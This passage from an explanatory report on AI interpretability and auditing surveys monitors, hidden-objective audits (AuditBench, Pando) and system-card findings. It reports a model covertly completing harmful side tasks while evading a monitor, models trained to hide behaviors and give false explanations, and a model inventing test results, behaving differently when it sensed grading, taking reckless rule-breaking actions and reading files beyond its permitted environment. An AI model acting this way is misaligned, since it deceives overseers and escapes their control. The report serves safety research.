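Munigety also estimated the savings from a monitor based on these features in an imagined customer-service system. Suppose the model makes an error in 2 percent of replies, each missed error costs \$50, and each false alarm costs \$0.42. Without a monitor, the 20 errors in 1,000 replies would cost \$1,000. With the monitor at its best setting, the expected cost was about \$9. The costs and the error rate are assumptions, and picking between two names is far simpler than detecting harmful intent. But the best setting changed with the error rate and the relative cost of misses and false alarms, so a developer would need to measure both.

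Monitors that read only a model's text miss some problems. Anthropic instructed Mythos 5.1 to complete a harmful side task in secret while doing ordinary work, using prompts optimized to help it avoid detection. It finished the side task unnoticed in 16 to 17 percent of attempts when the monitor could read its reasoning, and in about 25 percent when the reasoning was hidden. This is a reason to try monitors that also use activations, although these results don't show that such monitors would have caught the attempts that went unnoticed.

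### Deciding whether to release a model

Before releasing a model, a developer wants to know whether it has problems that ordinary testing has missed. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams had the training data and access to the model's internals, and all three succeeded. The fourth had neither and failed. This suggests that more access helps auditors, but one model and four teams are very little evidence. The comparison also can't show which kind of access mattered, because the successful teams had both.

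*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) later tested interpretability tools on many more models. It used 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each given one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as excessive flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and trained not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the behavior.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the behavior in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool raised the success rate to 58 percent without access to the target's internals, by using another language model to write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text. Steering the target toward honesty lowered the success rate to 22 percent, and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit.

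The value of the internal tools depended on how the model had learned its behavior. Half of the models had learned it from documents describing it. In those with the weaker training against confession, internal tools raised the agent's success rate from 40 to 47 percent on average. In models that had learned from example conversations, the rate stayed at about 34 percent. An auditor who knows something about the training data can therefore better judge what an internal tool is likely to find. The agent did not have the training data, so the benchmark doesn't show whether the data would have been more useful than the tools.

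Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools often failed to help the agent even when they revealed useful evidence on their own. The agent used them too little, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or didn't turn the evidence into the right guess. Some of the poor results may therefore be due more to the agent than to the tool.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) found similarly mixed effects in models with planted medical biases. All three internal tools helped an AI auditor find racial biases, but for age biases, steering lowered the auditor's recovery score by 0.21. The more readily a model stated its bias, the more often the auditor found it through chat alone. This makes tools hard to compare, because an auditor that succeeds with an internal tool might have done as well without it.

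Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, controlled for this by choosing in advance how the models would explain their decisions. They fine-tuned 720 copies of a small Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule based on one to four of each input's ten properties. A third of the models learned to explain the true rule, a third learned to give a false explanation based on unrelated properties, and the rest learned no explanation.

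An AI agent predicted 90 of a model's decisions from ten others and the output of at most one tool. The table shows the percentage it predicted correctly.

| Extra information | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
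| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked best. When they didn't, only the gradient-based methods helped, and relevance patching, the better of the two, added about 4 to 5 points. It helped more with identifying which properties the rule used than with predicting decisions, because the agent still had trouble working out the exact thresholds. Its advantage grew to about 10 points when there were only three decisions to learn from.

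These results support component accounts less than they first appear to. The successful methods scored the ten input properties, which Zhang and colleagues would call feature attribution. The methods that described internal parts gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues also wrote a simple program that looked for short decision rules matching the ten examples, without access to the model's internals. It was right 77.1 percent of the time with no explanation and 78.5 percent with a false one, so good reasoning about the outputs could nearly match the best internal method. The program had an advantage, though, because it was written to look for the right kind of rule.

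The experiment used one small model and artificial rules, and the agent couldn't choose its own questions. Real problems are harder in most of these respects, so the failure of the internal tools is a reason for caution. It doesn't show that they would fail on a naturally developed flaw, or that presenting their output better wouldn't help.

In system cards, internal evidence instead helps developers judge whether to trust the behavioral tests. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a network that describes activations in words, mainly on transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged. In one coding session, the model reported that a strategy had won in its test runs, although it had no way to run code. According to the descriptions of its activations at that point, it was inventing the experiment. In another test, the model supported a dependent user over months of simulated time and behaved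 well, but the descriptions referred to a graded exercise that nobody had mentioned. If a model responds to signs of grading, its good behavior in tests is weaker evidence of how it will behave with real users.

In an earlier system card, from June 2026, Anthropic similarly reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions to reach a user's goal, and that its internals indicated it was aware of breaking the rules. Evidence of awareness helps separate misconduct from confusion, which may need different fixes. But descriptions of activations can be wrong. Munigety notes that earlier work on this method found it sometimes produced verifiably false claims about the text the model had read. The activations from Mythos 5.1 also came from an early version of the model, so developers would need to check important findings on the version they release.

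Behavioral tests have gaps too. Anthropic's automated audit used about 4,100 investigations per model, but an outside partner, rather than the audit, noticed the model reading files beyond its permitted environment. Testing by people who use different methods is probably more useful than another thousand investigations from the same audit.

A clean audit should change a release decision less than a finding of harm. Suppose 10 percent of models have a hidden flaw, and an audit finds it 58 percent of the time with no false alarms. After a clean result, the chance of a flaw is

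$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.42}{0.1 \times 0.42 + 0.9} \approx 4.5\%$$

The risk has fallen by about half. Repeating the audit may lower it much less than this calculation suggests, because some flaws are hard to find in any audit. The 58 percent figure is also generous, since the agent in *AuditBench* knew that every model had a planted behavior and had ten guesses.

### Telling a regulator what caused the behavior

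Developers already report on these risks under several sets of rules. Anthropic says the rules it follows include California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A regulator who asks what caused a model's behavior may base a requirement on the answer, so the answer needs careful wording.

Joshi and colleagues recommend matching each claim to the kind of evidence behind it, using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder. The lowest rung covers associations, the next covers the effects of interventions, and the highest covers what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim from a higher one. Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to refusal, but only to a model's internals. The last column below extends it to training data.

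| Evidence | Supported claim about components | Supported claim about training data |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Refusal can be predicted from activations in this layer | These examples resemble the unwanted answers |
| Intervention | Changing these activations changes refusals on the tested prompts | Retraining without these examples lowers the rate on average |
| Counterfactual | On this prompt, the change would have caused a refusal | Without these examples, this training run would have produced a model that refused here |

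A developer who has only an influence ranking has the weakest form of evidence about retraining, because the scores predict the result of an intervention that nobody has carried out. Retraining with several seeds supports a claim about the average result, but a claim about a particular run also depends on what researchers hold fixed.

A typical overstatement about components is that researchers have found *the* mechanism, when they have shown only that changing one set of components changes the behavior on the tested prompts. A more accurate report would describe the intervention, the prompts and the size of the change, and mention any other circuits that passed the same tests.

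Such overstatements seem to be common. Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them, and found that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. This was a pilot study, and its results depend on how readers interpret words like "encodes", which some researchers use loosely. A regulator is even less likely than a researcher to know which meaning the author intended.

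Developers who have tested only one account can still report it truthfully. They can usefully say "Removing these tasks reduced the cheating in three retrained models" even if nobody knows which components were involved. They can also usefully say "We found tasks that rewarded cheating and have removed them", but this describes a suspected cause and leaves open whether the removal worked.

### When a test is worth its price

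Retraining takes time and computation, so a developer may be tempted to act on the preferred account right away. Suppose that applying the wrong fix costs 10, that a retraining test costs 1, and that the preferred account is wrong 40 percent of the time. These numbers are invented. Acting without the test has an expected loss of

$$0.4 \times 10 = 4$$

If the test leaves a 10 percent chance of choosing the wrong fix, the expected loss is

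$$1 + 0.1 \times 10 = 2$$

The test halves the loss. In general, let $L$ be the cost of a wrong fix, $p$ the chance of error before the test, $q$ the chance of error after it, and $c$ the cost of the test. The test is worth its price if

$$c < (p - q)L$$

Here the right-hand side is 3, so the test is worth up to 3 to the developer. With the other numbers unchanged, the test is no longer worth running if the account is wrong less than 20 percent of the time, or if the loss from a wrong fix is less than about 3.3. The loss from a wrong steering change may be smaller than that if someone can reverse the change in minutes. The loss from wrongly releasing a model's parameters is far larger, because nobody can undo the release. If $L$ were 100, the test would be worth up to 30.

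Testing is also unnecessary if every possible result would lead to the same decision. If both accounts give a developer good reason to hold a model back, the developer doesn't need to find out which one is right until it's time to repair the model.

A less accurate test can be the better choice if it uses fewer resources. Suppose running a test on a small proxy model adds 0.2 to the expected loss and leaves a 25 percent chance of error. The total expected loss is 2.7, which is worse than the 2 from full retraining but much better than acting without a test. If running full retraining added 2 instead of 1, its total would rise to 3 and the proxy test would be the better choice.

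The hardest number to estimate is $p$, because nobody has measured how often data accounts or component accounts lead developers to the wrong fix. Developers could start estimating it by recording the fix that each account supports and what happens after retraining. Until they have these records, disagreement between the accounts is a good reason to assume that $p$ is high.

Waiting for a test result also adds to the expected loss. If the flawed model causes harm worth 1 per week and the test takes four weeks, testing first has an expected loss of 6, including 4 from the delay, so it would be better to apply the preferred fix immediately. If a monitor or a temporary steering change prevents three-quarters of that harm with little added loss, the loss from the delay falls to 1 and the total falls to 3, so testing first is again the better choice.
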